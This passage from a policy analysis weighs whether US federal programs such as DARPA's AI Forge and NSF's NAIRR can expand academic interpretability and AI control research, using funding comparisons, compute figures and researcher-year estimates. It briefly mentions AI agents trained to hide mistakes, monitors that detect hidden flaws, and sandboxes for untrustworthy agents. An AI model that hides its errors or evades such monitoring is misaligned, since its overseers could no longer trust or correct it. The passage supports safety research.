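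These rules screen applicants but don't show whether the winners did anything new, which an evaluator would have to check afterward. One simple test is to take a winning proposal and the same laboratory's previous one, delete the funder's favored words from both, and ask experts who don't know which is which to compare the aims and methods. If they can't find a difference, the new project is probably the old one relabeled.

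A project's experiments are better evidence than its name of whether the research has changed. Suppose an engineer who has spent ten years detecting faults in industrial robots wins a grant for AI control. If the new project still tests the fault detector on worn-out motors, only the name has changed, but testing it on an AI agent trained to hide its mistakes would make the project new, even though most of the mathematics is old.

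Citations help show whether a paper has moved into a new field or only been relabeled, but they can mislead in both directions. A relabeled paper can add a few fashionable references to its introduction, while a paper that does enter a new field may still cite the old one, as Baker's first Alzheimer's paper would naturally cite years of work on senescent cells. A more sensible test is whether the paper depends on results from the new field, for example by using its data, test problems or animals. Furman and colleagues trusted citations because follow-on work nearly always had to use the cells that the founding papers described. Most AI research has no such physical link to earlier papers.

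None of these tests can show whether the program led to research that would not have happened otherwise, so evaluators would also need to follow the rejected applicants. If most of them carried out their proposed projects anyway, the program mainly changed who funded the work.

### Which of these cases resembles AI control?

| Field | Dedicated money | Duration | Existing expertise | Other funders |
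|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Federal money for old cell lines only | Limits from 2001 to 2009 | A handful of laboratories, with many in related fields | Companies, donors and later states |
| Gun violence | Very little after 1996; $25 million a year from 2020 | Two decades of neglect, then yearly appropriations | Few specialists, many public health researchers | Some foundations |
| Alzheimer's | Hundreds of millions of dollars added each year | Yearly earmark since fiscal year 2016 | A large field | Foundations and drug companies |
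| Nanotechnology | Agencies' own budgets, with some dedicated programs | More than two decades | A large field under other names | Companies and other governments |
| AI control | AI Forge, shared with interpretability and robustness | Twelve-month projects, new calls about every six months | Few specialists, many machine learning researchers | AI companies and philanthropies |

In size, AI control is most like gun violence research in 2020, a small field with a modest amount of new federal money and many researchers in related fields who could join it. Publications on gun violence rose quickly, which gives some reason for optimism. But many public health researchers already had the data and skills to study guns, and some had stayed away because the subject seemed dangerous for their careers. No such fear keeps computer scientists away from AI control, so AI Forge can't quickly increase publications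 by removing it.

Private money allowed stem cell research to recover from a federal restriction, and it already pays for AI control without any federal push. The stem cell recovery was strongest at elite universities, so federal grants probably matter most to researchers with the least access to private money.

AI control, like nanotechnology, is a broad label. DARPA can limit relabeling by writing specific challenges and rejecting proposals that only use the right words, but a budget memo that merely names the topic provides no such safeguard.

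The federal push least resembles the Alzheimer's surge, which has the best evidence of established scientists changing fields. Part of the difference is money, but duration may matter as much. The government's first modest funding increases for Alzheimer's, announced in 2012, caught Baker's attention. Baker applied in 2015 and won a grant in 2017. A computer scientist who took that long to respond to the July 2025 Action Plan would receive a first grant in 2030, after about eight more AI Forge cycles. Machine learning moves faster than biology, but researchers still have to believe funding will be available when they are ready to apply.

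The best evidence from these cases concerns the 2001 limits on stem cell funding, and the effects of a restriction may not predict those of encouragement. Dropping a topic is easier than taking one up, as with the economists who avoided flagged words in 2025. The stem cell limits also affected scientists who badly wanted to do the research and looked for ways around the rules, whereas a call for AI control has to attract people who have so far chosen to work on something else.

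The 2001 restriction on federal stem cell funding had less effect because scientists were determined to choose their own research, and that determination would also weaken federal efforts to encourage a field. The elite laboratories that got around the restriction had money, reputation and good contacts. A laboratory with the same advantages today can ignore a federal call for proposals, or win the grant with a project it was already planning.

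## Do compute, model access and people limit academic work more than grants?

Money probably still limits university work on interpretability and AI control more than compute does. By April 2025, NSF had approved more than half of the requests for time on its shared AI computers. A British funding program for AI alignment research (making AI systems behave as people intend) could fund fewer than one application in ten. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and training them takes longer than most grants last. Grants can ease these limits, but they can't provide access to the internals of the leading commercial models, which companies keep secret.

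### What a few GPUs can do

Researchers run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In a 2024 survey cited by *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Companies have far more. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Princeton announced in 2024 that it was buying 300 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and Meta announced the same week that it was buying 350,000.

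This gap matters most for training large models, but most interpretability researchers study models that someone else has already trained. What they mainly need is enough GPU memory to hold the model. At the usual precision, each of a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up two bytes:

$$\text{memory in gigabytes}\approx 2\times\text{parameters in billions}$$

For some well-known open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that works out as follows:

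| Model | Parameters | Memory | 80-gigabyte GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 17 |

These are minimums, because the experiment also needs memory. Still, a group with four 80-gigabyte GPUs can study a 70-billion-parameter model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, also say the work gets much harder just above that size. Researchers then have to split the model across many GPUs and adapt their experiment to the split model, which requires an engineer.

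Some questions do require training a model, such as how a behavior develops as the model learns. Academics can train small models to study this. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found in *$100K or 100 Days* that four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days.

Interpretability researchers have mostly studied models much smaller than four good GPUs can run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 percent. Much better open-weight models were available for part of that time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering barriers partly explain this. But small models also have scientific advantages, since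 they are easier to understand completely and a student can repeat an experiment on one a hundred times in an afternoon. The survey is also more than two years old.

When CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, more of them named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued, and lack of data was a more common reason to reject a project than lack of compute. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. The survey predates today's largest models, so compute may matter more now.

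Compute is also hard to separate from grants, because grants pay for GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. More computing was correlated with more national funding and more citations. This may be only because the groups that win grants have better students. A study of leading language-processing conferences, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), reached the conclusion in its title.

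### The National AI Research Resource

Federal help with compute comes mainly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads and launched as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on federally funded supercomputers with cloud credits, models and software from companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026, and by September NSF counted over 800 projects. That month NSF announced an operations center for NAIRR, and Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was becoming a permanent part of the agency.

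Getting time is quick by the standards of federal grants. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the process:

1. A researcher sends in a request of at most three pages, at any time of year.
2. Two or more reviewers judge it in a roughly monthly round.
3. A committee from the organizations that supply the resources matches successful requests to particular machines, and may reduce the amount.
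4. The researcher hears within three months, waits one to three weeks for access, and has to use the time within twelve months.

NAIRR's criteria include readiness and experience with the proposed kind of work, so it favors established groups, as AI Forge does. But NAIRR also has a start-up option that gives newcomers up to three months on one machine. The optional project description is one page long, and reviewers decide within two weeks. A computer vision professor curious about interpretability could try the subject this way before giving up other work.

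NSF doesn't appear to have published how much of NAIRR's computing time went to safety or interpretability, but partial lists include a fair amount of such work. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) listed eight allocations at the University of Utah in June, two of which concern the robustness or misalignment of language models. Two of the five projects NSF highlighted for the pilot's second anniversary deal with attacks on AI coding assistants and with the internals of language models. But NSF chose those five for publicity, and one university is a tiny sample. It would be easy to get a better figure by classifying the project abstracts on the NAIRR website.

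NAIRR's stated goals have put more emphasis on interpretability and security since the AI Action Plan, but its rules for applicants now give interpretability less priority than they did in 2024. In April 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) listed one of the goals as "Advance public trust in AI". By July 2026, NSF had changed it to "Advance AI interpretability, security and trust", which seems to reflect the Action Plan. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for applications, in 2024, was mainly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including interpretability and resistance to adversarial attacks. By January 2026, interpretability shared one of six focus areas with AI methods for scientific discovery, so an interpretability researcher now has about the same priority as a biologist with a promising use for AI.

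Even the 2024 priority was loose. The first 35 projects included work on language model safety, but also on permafrost, agricultural pests and aquatic science, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

### Is there enough computing time to go around?

NAIRR's computing power is modest. In 2024 CSET estimated it at about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5 percent of that came from one supercomputer, Summit. By January 2026 Summit was no longer on NAIRR's resource list, which had about 1,360 H100-class chips and some 2,100 older Nvidia GPUs. The cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause".

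If all those chips ran around the clock for NAIRR alone, they would supply about 31 million GPU-hours a year. NAIRR received requests for nearly 100 million in its first year, according to *One Year In*, a review by OpenMined, one of NAIRR's nonprofit partners. Anyone who wants to train a large model there faces a shortage.

Most interpretability projects need much less compute. A student who keeps two GPUs busy for six weeks uses about 2,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for many experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model and is one fifty-thousandth of what researchers requested that year. By April 2025 NSF had approved 350 of the roughly 600 requests it had received, and some of the rest may still have been under review. So a lack of compute probably doesn't stop a typical interpretability project at a university that knows how to request compute.

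Many universities may lack people who can use computing resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. An expert quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that GPU clusters are not enough "unless there is somebody that knows how to use them properly". The nonprofit OpenMined learned a similar lesson in its first year with NAIRR, according to its *Two Years In*. NSF seems to agree. Its $100 million call for state and regional AI hubs, due in November 2026, pays for people but not GPUs, according to *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that serves grant applicants.

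States have also started to buy supercomputers. Utah, its university and private partners are spending $50 million on one with 264 Nvidia H200 GPUs, about a fifth as many as all of NAIRR's H100-class GPUs. The Action Plan proposed making compute cheaper through a financial market where researchers and startups could buy it more flexibly. The Wilson Center found no sign of a federal market of this kind by August 2026.

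### Why some experiments need the inside of a model

Most users of a commercial AI model reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs and receive outputs. That is enough for a lot of AI control research. For example, testing whether a weaker model detects when a stronger one hides a flaw in a program requires only reading what both models write. OpenAI has offered NAIRR researchers up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, and credits suit this kind of study well.

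Interpretability research usually needs more than API access. In a simple example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues feed Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and pause the calculation at one of the model's layers. They set three neurons there to a high value, then let the calculation continue. The model completes the phrase with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". Because they changed only those three values, they know that the neurons can cause the reversal. An API would have let them see the model's answers, but they couldn't have run this test.

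In other experiments, researchers measure how small internal changes would affect a model's answer, edit its parameters directly, or train a second model to interpret the first one's activity. Control researchers also need internal access if they want a monitor that tracks a model's internal activity rather than its text.

Open-weight models allow all of this, and a university with enough GPUs can run them without anyone's permission. For larger models, NSF funded the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) with a $9 million award to Northeastern University, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, houses the machines.

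NDIF keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with NNsight, NDIF's free software, which turns the code into a compact description of what to read or change inside the model. NDIF's server runs the model with those changes and sends back only the requested results. On an ordinary supercomputer, each user would have to reserve machines and load a separate copy of the model, even for an experiment that takes less than a second. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, and people who don't write code can use a web version.

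NDIF is small for a national facility. Its home page in mid-2026, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four older GPUs each, 32 GPUs in all. The H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, so they can hold Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek R1 at the same time, even if R1 takes one byte per parameter. That is presumably why the page labels those two models "warm" and the smaller Llama models "hot".

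More than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight. That is a good return on $9 million, which would pay for six AI Forge projects at the first-cycle cap, but it is weak evidence of how many papers needed NDIF. NNsight also runs on a researcher's own GPUs, and a paper that used it on a model with 8 billion parameters would probably exist without NDIF. A better measure would be the number of papers on models too large for the researchers' own machines. NDIF doesn't seem to have published that number, or how many people use the service.

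NSF made this award well before the Action Plan named interpretability, so the plan didn't prompt it. The award is still a good way to add interpretability research, because it makes the subject easier for everyone to try without first having to win a competition.

Outside researchers can't study the internals of the leading commercial models. AI Forge supplies its winners with computing and model access, but an ordinary API would not let them repeat the three-neuron experiment on a company's best model. They therefore can't check whether a finding about Llama also holds for that model. This is a serious handicap for AI control research, because the strongest models most need controlling. More grants wouldn't help, because the government would have to negotiate access with the companies or the researchers would have to work for them.

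### People

Many researchers go to work for AI companies, which can pay far more than universities. Industry now produces more than 90 percent of notable frontier models, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by the consulting firm BCG. Someone with a new PhD in interpretability who wants to study the strongest models therefore also has a scientific reason to join a company.

That figure measures who builds models, though, not who studies them. In the earlier count of generative AI papers, the universities published more on safety and reliability than the companies did. The field loses a teacher when a researcher moves to a company, but the researcher may keep publishing.

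There is some evidence that grants are in shorter supply than researchers. In early 2026 the British government's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 research teams, after receiving over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries (Griffin 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Some of the 740 or so unsuccessful applications were surely weak, and some came from mathematicians and economists who relabeled what they already did. But if only one in five was worth funding, the program turned down nearly 150 worthwhile projects. NAIRR's much higher approval rate isn't strictly comparable, because many of its applicants already have a grant and ask only for machine time, but this itself suggests that grants are harder to get than machine time.

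Money for training is shrinking. NSF's graduate fellowships fund students in all the sciences, who can take the money to the laboratory of their choice. The agency expects to award 1,500 fellowships for fiscal year 2027, down from nearly 2,600, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*.

A fellowship can have a longer effect than a project grant of the same size. Suppose a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year with tuition and overhead (an invented figure, for scale). The $1.5 million that AI Forge offers for one project would support fifteen students for a year, after which they would need other money and might well change topics to get it. Spent on fellowships, the same sum would support three students through five-year doctorates. A student who has spent five years on AI control has skills, contacts and a publication record that make it hard to leave the field, just as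 an established biologist's make it hard to leave biology.

A faculty post could do even more, since a professor hired at 35 may stay for thirty years and graduate twenty students. Universities rarely create such a post because of a twelve-month grant, but they might if an agency paid the first few years of salary and the university promised to take over. Both ideas are slow. A student who starts in 2027 finishes around 2032, and nobody can say what AI control will need by then. No good study has tested whether fellows in a targeted subject stay in it, so the case for these ideas rests on reasoning and on the fact that NIH's targeted grants stopped having an effect once the money ran out.

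NSF fellowships also exclude many of the people who do the work. Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can hold them, and many doctoral students in US computer science come from abroad. Most of NAIRR's resources are open to any researcher in the United States, and AI Forge lets foreign students work on projects after a review, but neither helps a student who can't get a visa. If a laboratory loses two of its four interpretability students to visa problems, a new grant can't quickly replace them.

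### Does official approval make a topic safer?

A priority document might also draw academics to a subject without funding them, by making it a safer choice. An assistant professor comes up for tenure after about six years, and the colleagues who vote may never have heard of AI control. The candidate's case could be helped by pointing out that a White House strategy lists the subject and that DARPA funds it. A department head could use the same argument to ask a dean for a new post. A reviewer who would normally dismiss a paper on deceptive AI models as science fiction might read it more patiently.

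Nobody appears to have measured whether a federal priority changes hiring, tenure or peer review in computer science, so any claim about these effects is conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. A gun violence researcher called federal money a "legitimator", and in 2025 economists avoided politically flagged topics even in papers with no federal funding. Academics clearly pay attention to what the federal government approves of. But in both cases they had something to fear, and lifting a threat is a stronger signal than naming a topic as a priority.

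AI control has more to gain than interpretability from being named in federal strategy, because the large machine learning conferences already accept hundreds of papers on interpretability but only a handful on control. Researchers could measure the benefit by sending reviewers the same abstract on AI control, with a sentence about its place in federal strategy added to half of the copies, and comparing the scores.

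Approval from this source may also put people off. AI Forge is partly a DARPA program, and one of its aims is to get AI into military use. Some computer scientists won't take defense money on principle. A foreign student may worry about how a defense project will look at home. Others may avoid anything the current administration has adopted while it holds up NSF grants. Nobody knows how many people feel this way about AI control, and they would be hard to count because they don't apply.

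NAIRR's history suggests that a program can continue even as administrations tie it to different policies. Congress ordered the planning for it in a 2020 law. In 2024 the Department of Energy credited the pilot to President Biden's executive order on AI, and two years later NSF described the next phase as consistent with President Trump's Action Plan. A student who needs GPU time can ignore these changes, but it is harder to ignore the source of a grant when the money comes from a military agency and a council that includes its officials chooses who gets it. In 2023, a researcher with objections to DARPA could apply to NSF's own program on safe learning systems instead. AI Forge distributes both agencies' money through a single program.

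## How far could a program of this size enlarge the field?

Ten AI Forge awards a year would probably add the work of about 50 full-time researchers to interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. That might enlarge the worldwide AI safety field by 8 percent and the US part of it by at least a quarter. These figures are rough, because nobody has measured how much of the work universities would have done anyway, and AI systems may soon do much of it.

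### The calculation

A researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year. The number of researcher-years that a program adds is:

$$\text{added researcher-years}=\frac{\text{money spent on labor}}{\text{full cost of a researcher-year}}\times\text{additionality}$$

Suppose DARPA makes ten awards of $1.5 million, the cap in AI Forge's first cycle, and a researcher-year costs $150,000 including overhead. The $15 million then buys 100 researcher-years. Nearly all of the money can count as labor because the program supplies computing separately. If 25 percent of the funded work would not have happened otherwise, the program adds 25 researcher-years. At 50 percent it adds 50, and at 75 percent it adds 75.

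The $150,000 figure is an assumption. GovSignals lists the kinds of costs a team may charge to its budget but gives no rates. The next table tests the figure on two hypothetical teams, using assumed yearly costs that include overhead.

| | Assumed cost per person | Team with many students | Team with many postdocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | $300,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | $150,000 | 4 | 8 |
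| Doctoral students | $100,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Travel and other costs | | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Researcher-years for $1.5 million | | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Cost per researcher-year | | $132,000 | $160,000 |

A project that must show results within twelve months will probably favor postdoctoral researchers, who need less training, so $150,000 is a reasonable round number.

The number of awards is also uncertain. DARPA anticipated only "several" a year, and ten is a generous reading of that. The table below varies the number of awards and their size, within the range DARPA mentioned in June.

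| Awards in a year | Researcher-years paid for | New at 25% | New at 50% | New at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of $750,000 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 of $1.5 million | 100 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 10 of $3 million | 200 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

For comparison, NSF awarded $10.9 million for safe AI systems under an earlier program, which would buy about 73 researcher-years at the same price.

The 50 percent figure for additionality is a guess. The true figure could be lower, because AI Forge's terms suit established groups, which may submit projects they were already planning. It could be higher if many groups have good projects but no money for them, as the large number of applications to Britain's Alignment Project suggests.

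### The size of the field

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety differ mainly because they count different people. The newest estimate for the companies is a rough tally in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI focused on safety. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The tally doesn't define a safety job, so it may include people who moderate content or write policy.

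Published papers give a broader count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords typical of safety or ethics research. They then had a language model check the matches. They found 9,634 authors whose papers were purely about safety, of whom only 1,233 had written two or more. The count includes authors at universities and companies in any country.

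The 1,233 repeat authors are the better measure of the field, because many of the others probably helped with one paper and then returned to other topics. Few of the 1,233 can have worked on safety full time for six years. If we assume they spend half their time on it, they are equivalent to about 620 full-time researchers, and adding 50 would be an increase of 8 percent. The true increase could be smaller, because Roytburg and Miller classify another 2,328 repeat authors as mixed for combining safety with ethics, and some of those surely work mainly on safety.

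Federal money goes to US universities, so its effect would be concentrated there. US authors appeared on 21 percent of safety papers in the Emerging Technology Observatory's latest count and 30 percent in the previous one. If the same shares apply to the 620, the United States has 130 to 190 full-time researchers, including those at companies. Adding 50 would enlarge that group by a quarter to two fifths. This estimate is rough because the Observatory defines safety much more broadly than Roytburg and Miller do.

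The field is also growing quickly without the program. According to Silva and Oduro's yearly totals, the ten conferences they studied accepted about 35 safety papers in 2020 and 1,290 in 2025. The number roughly doubled every year, and at that rate the field would grow by 8 percent in six weeks. The number of researchers has surely grown more slowly than the number of papers, but even at 20 percent a year, another assumed figure, it would grow by 8 percent in about five months. The program matters more if it supports work that is not benefiting from this growth.

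### Longer grants and new entrants

The basic formula gives the same result whether $15 million pays 100 people for one year or 20 people for five. That may be nearly right for an established group, but it is wrong for newcomers, who have to learn the subject first.

Suppose a newcomer spends six months learning before producing anything useful. Then 100 newcomers on one-year awards would do 50 researcher-years of useful work, while 20 newcomers on five-year awards would do 90. The next table combines these figures with different guesses about additionality, which should be higher for newcomers because they would otherwise have worked on something else.

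| Who gets the $15 million | Additionality (assumed) | Added useful work, one-year awards | Added useful work, five-year awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established groups with other funding | 25% | 25 | 25 |
| Established groups short of money | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Newcomers | 75% | 38 | 68 |

With one-year awards, DARPA adds more research by funding established groups, provided they are short of money. Newcomers are the better choice when awards last longer. The comparison leaves out the extra pay newcomers may need to switch, and if a newcomer's year cost twice as much, the bottom row would fall to 19 and 34. It also assumes, optimistically, that newcomers do equally good work once they have learned the subject.

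The government already funds some AI research for longer periods. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* call offered $16 million to $20 million per institute over four to five years, or about $4 million a year. At $150,000 per researcher per year, one institute could employ about 27 people for the full term. An institute award would be far more useful than an AI Forge award to a professor starting an AI control group from nothing, but a professor without a record in the subject would struggle to win one.

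### Narrow topics and broad ones

Fifty new researcher-years would enlarge AI control proportionally far more than interpretability. If DARPA divided the money equally among the three subjects, as it did its first list of challenges, each would receive $5 million, enough for about 33 researcher-years. At 50 percent additionality, about 17 of those would be new. Assuming also that a researcher-year produces half a conference paper, each subject would gain about eight papers. That would add about 1 percent to the 657 interpretability papers in the LessWrong count, but would nearly double its nine papers on AI control.

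But much of the money under the control heading could go to other kinds of work. One of the five control challenges in DARPA's AI Forge report is about provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where an AI system's parts came from and what has changed since the last version. The suggested methods include cryptographic signing and secure registries. This is useful research, but a group that works on ordinary software security could win the award without changing its research much.

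The challenge closest to AI control in the narrow sense concerns AI agents that may themselves be untrustworthy. It calls for secure sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA suggests ways to avoid checking every action in advance, such as requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing a sample of the rest. If DARPA divided the $15 million equally among the fifteen challenges, this one would get $1 million, enough for fewer than seven researcher-years. Five of those would be new if 75 percent of the funded work would not have happened otherwise.

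A narrow call should put a larger share of its money into work that wouldn't otherwise happen than a broad one, since fewer groups can answer it with research they already do. It may also attract few good proposals. DARPA could then leave some of the money unspent or accept proposals that only loosely fit the challenge, and either would reduce the researcher-years the call adds to AI control.

### Ten times the money

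At $150 million a year, the formula gives 1,000 researcher-years, of which 500 are new at 50 percent additionality. That amount is within reason for the federal government, at under 4 percent of estimated federal AI research spending for 2025, but it is more than five times what the seven institutes in NSF's call would cost per year.

The difficulty is finding 1,000 people. The whole field has an estimated 620 full-time researchers, so most of the new staff would have to come from elsewhere. Consulting firms are one possible source. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) screened 2,121 organizations and found 403 that offered machine learning consulting. These had almost 3.3 million employees, but only 1,121 were highly technical machine learning researchers, by the median estimate (80 percent confidence interval: 252 to 3,165).

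Few of the firms were available or suitable, either. The study approached 97 companies about a work trial in technical AI safety. Twenty applied, eight received invitations, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. AI Forge allows consultants and industry partners on a university's team if Riverside Research approves. Such firms could therefore fill some gaps, but they couldn't supply hundreds of researchers in a year.

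A tenfold increase in spending would therefore probably add much less than ten times as much research. If competition for staff raised the cost of a researcher-year to $200,000, the money would buy 750 researcher-years. If the increase also attracted more relabeled projects and lowered additionality to 30 percent, only 225 of those would be new, or 4.5 times the original 50. Additionality could instead rise, because a larger program would reach groups that have no other source of money. Either way, expanding over five or six years would help, because it would give doctoral students time to finish their training.

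### Students, other fields and quality

The projection covers only the years when awards are active, so it leaves out the program's effect on careers. Suppose the 100 researcher-years include 50 students, and three of them spend the next ten years in the field because of the program. Those three would add 30 researcher-years to the projected total of 50. A small change in how many students stay can therefore affect the total as much as a large change in additionality.

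In Roytburg and Miller's count, only 13 percent of authors who wrote purely about safety had a second paper, which suggests that most don't stay. But the field grew so fast that many first papers were recent, and the count lacked the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. It also moved authors to the mixed group if their second paper touched on ethics. The 13 percent figure therefore underestimates the share who stay, but the true share is unknown.

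The formula also omits what other fields lose. A postdoctoral researcher who joins an interpretability project might otherwise have worked on medical imaging, so the gain to science as a whole is smaller than the gain to interpretability. The loss to other fields may be large, since targeted NIH grants raised scientists' total output only modestly in Myers's study.

A researcher-year of poor work also contributes less than a year of good work. One project that produced a reliable test for hidden goals in AI models could be worth more than the other nine awards combined. An average doesn't show this difference, and most projects in a program that seeks out risky ideas are likely to contribute little.

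### When AI does part of the research

These figures all measure human labor, and AI systems could soon be much cheaper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how many AI researchers a company could run at once. OpenAI's computers can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction.

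This projection assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost about as much to run as today's. It also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity is available for research, though much of it serves customers. Even so, the lowest estimate is 40,000 times the 50 researchers that AI Forge might add. If its AI systems were good enough, a company could match the program's labor with a tiny fraction of its computers.

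The cost comparison is similar. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 500,000 tokens a day would cost $5, or $1,250 over 250 working days, compared with $150,000 for a human researcher. The real saving would be smaller because experiments also need computing and people have to check the results.

*How much technical talent is there?* reported in March 2026 that no AI model passed the consultants' work trial. Newer models are considerably better, so the result might be different now.

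Some safety research should be easier to automate than the rest. Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics. When a computer can score an attempt, an AI system can try thousands of variations without waiting for a person. Human researchers would then be most useful for deciding what to measure and noticing when a good score doesn't mean the system being tested is safe.

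AI assistance would also help AI Forge's teams. If it doubled every researcher's productivity, the 50 added researchers would do the work of 100, but the program's share of the field would stay the same because researchers at AI companies would gain equally. That share would fall if the companies used better models or far more computing than a university could get.

Automation also changes what additionality means. Suppose an AI Forge team spends 2027 on a problem that an AI system could solve for a few thousand dollars in 2029. The program would have bought the answer two years early. That could still be worth $1.5 million if companies deploy risky systems in the meantime, but it is a different benefit from funding work that nobody would otherwise have done.

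DARPA's list includes research that could reduce the need for researchers. In its challenge on automated interpretability, DARPA asks for systems that explain AI behavior at scale, because methods that depend on expert analysis can't keep up as models grow. It warns that such systems could produce fluent but false explanations, so it also wants continuous verification. A team that solved both problems would make every other interpretability group more productive, but its work would still count as only about ten researcher-years in the formula.
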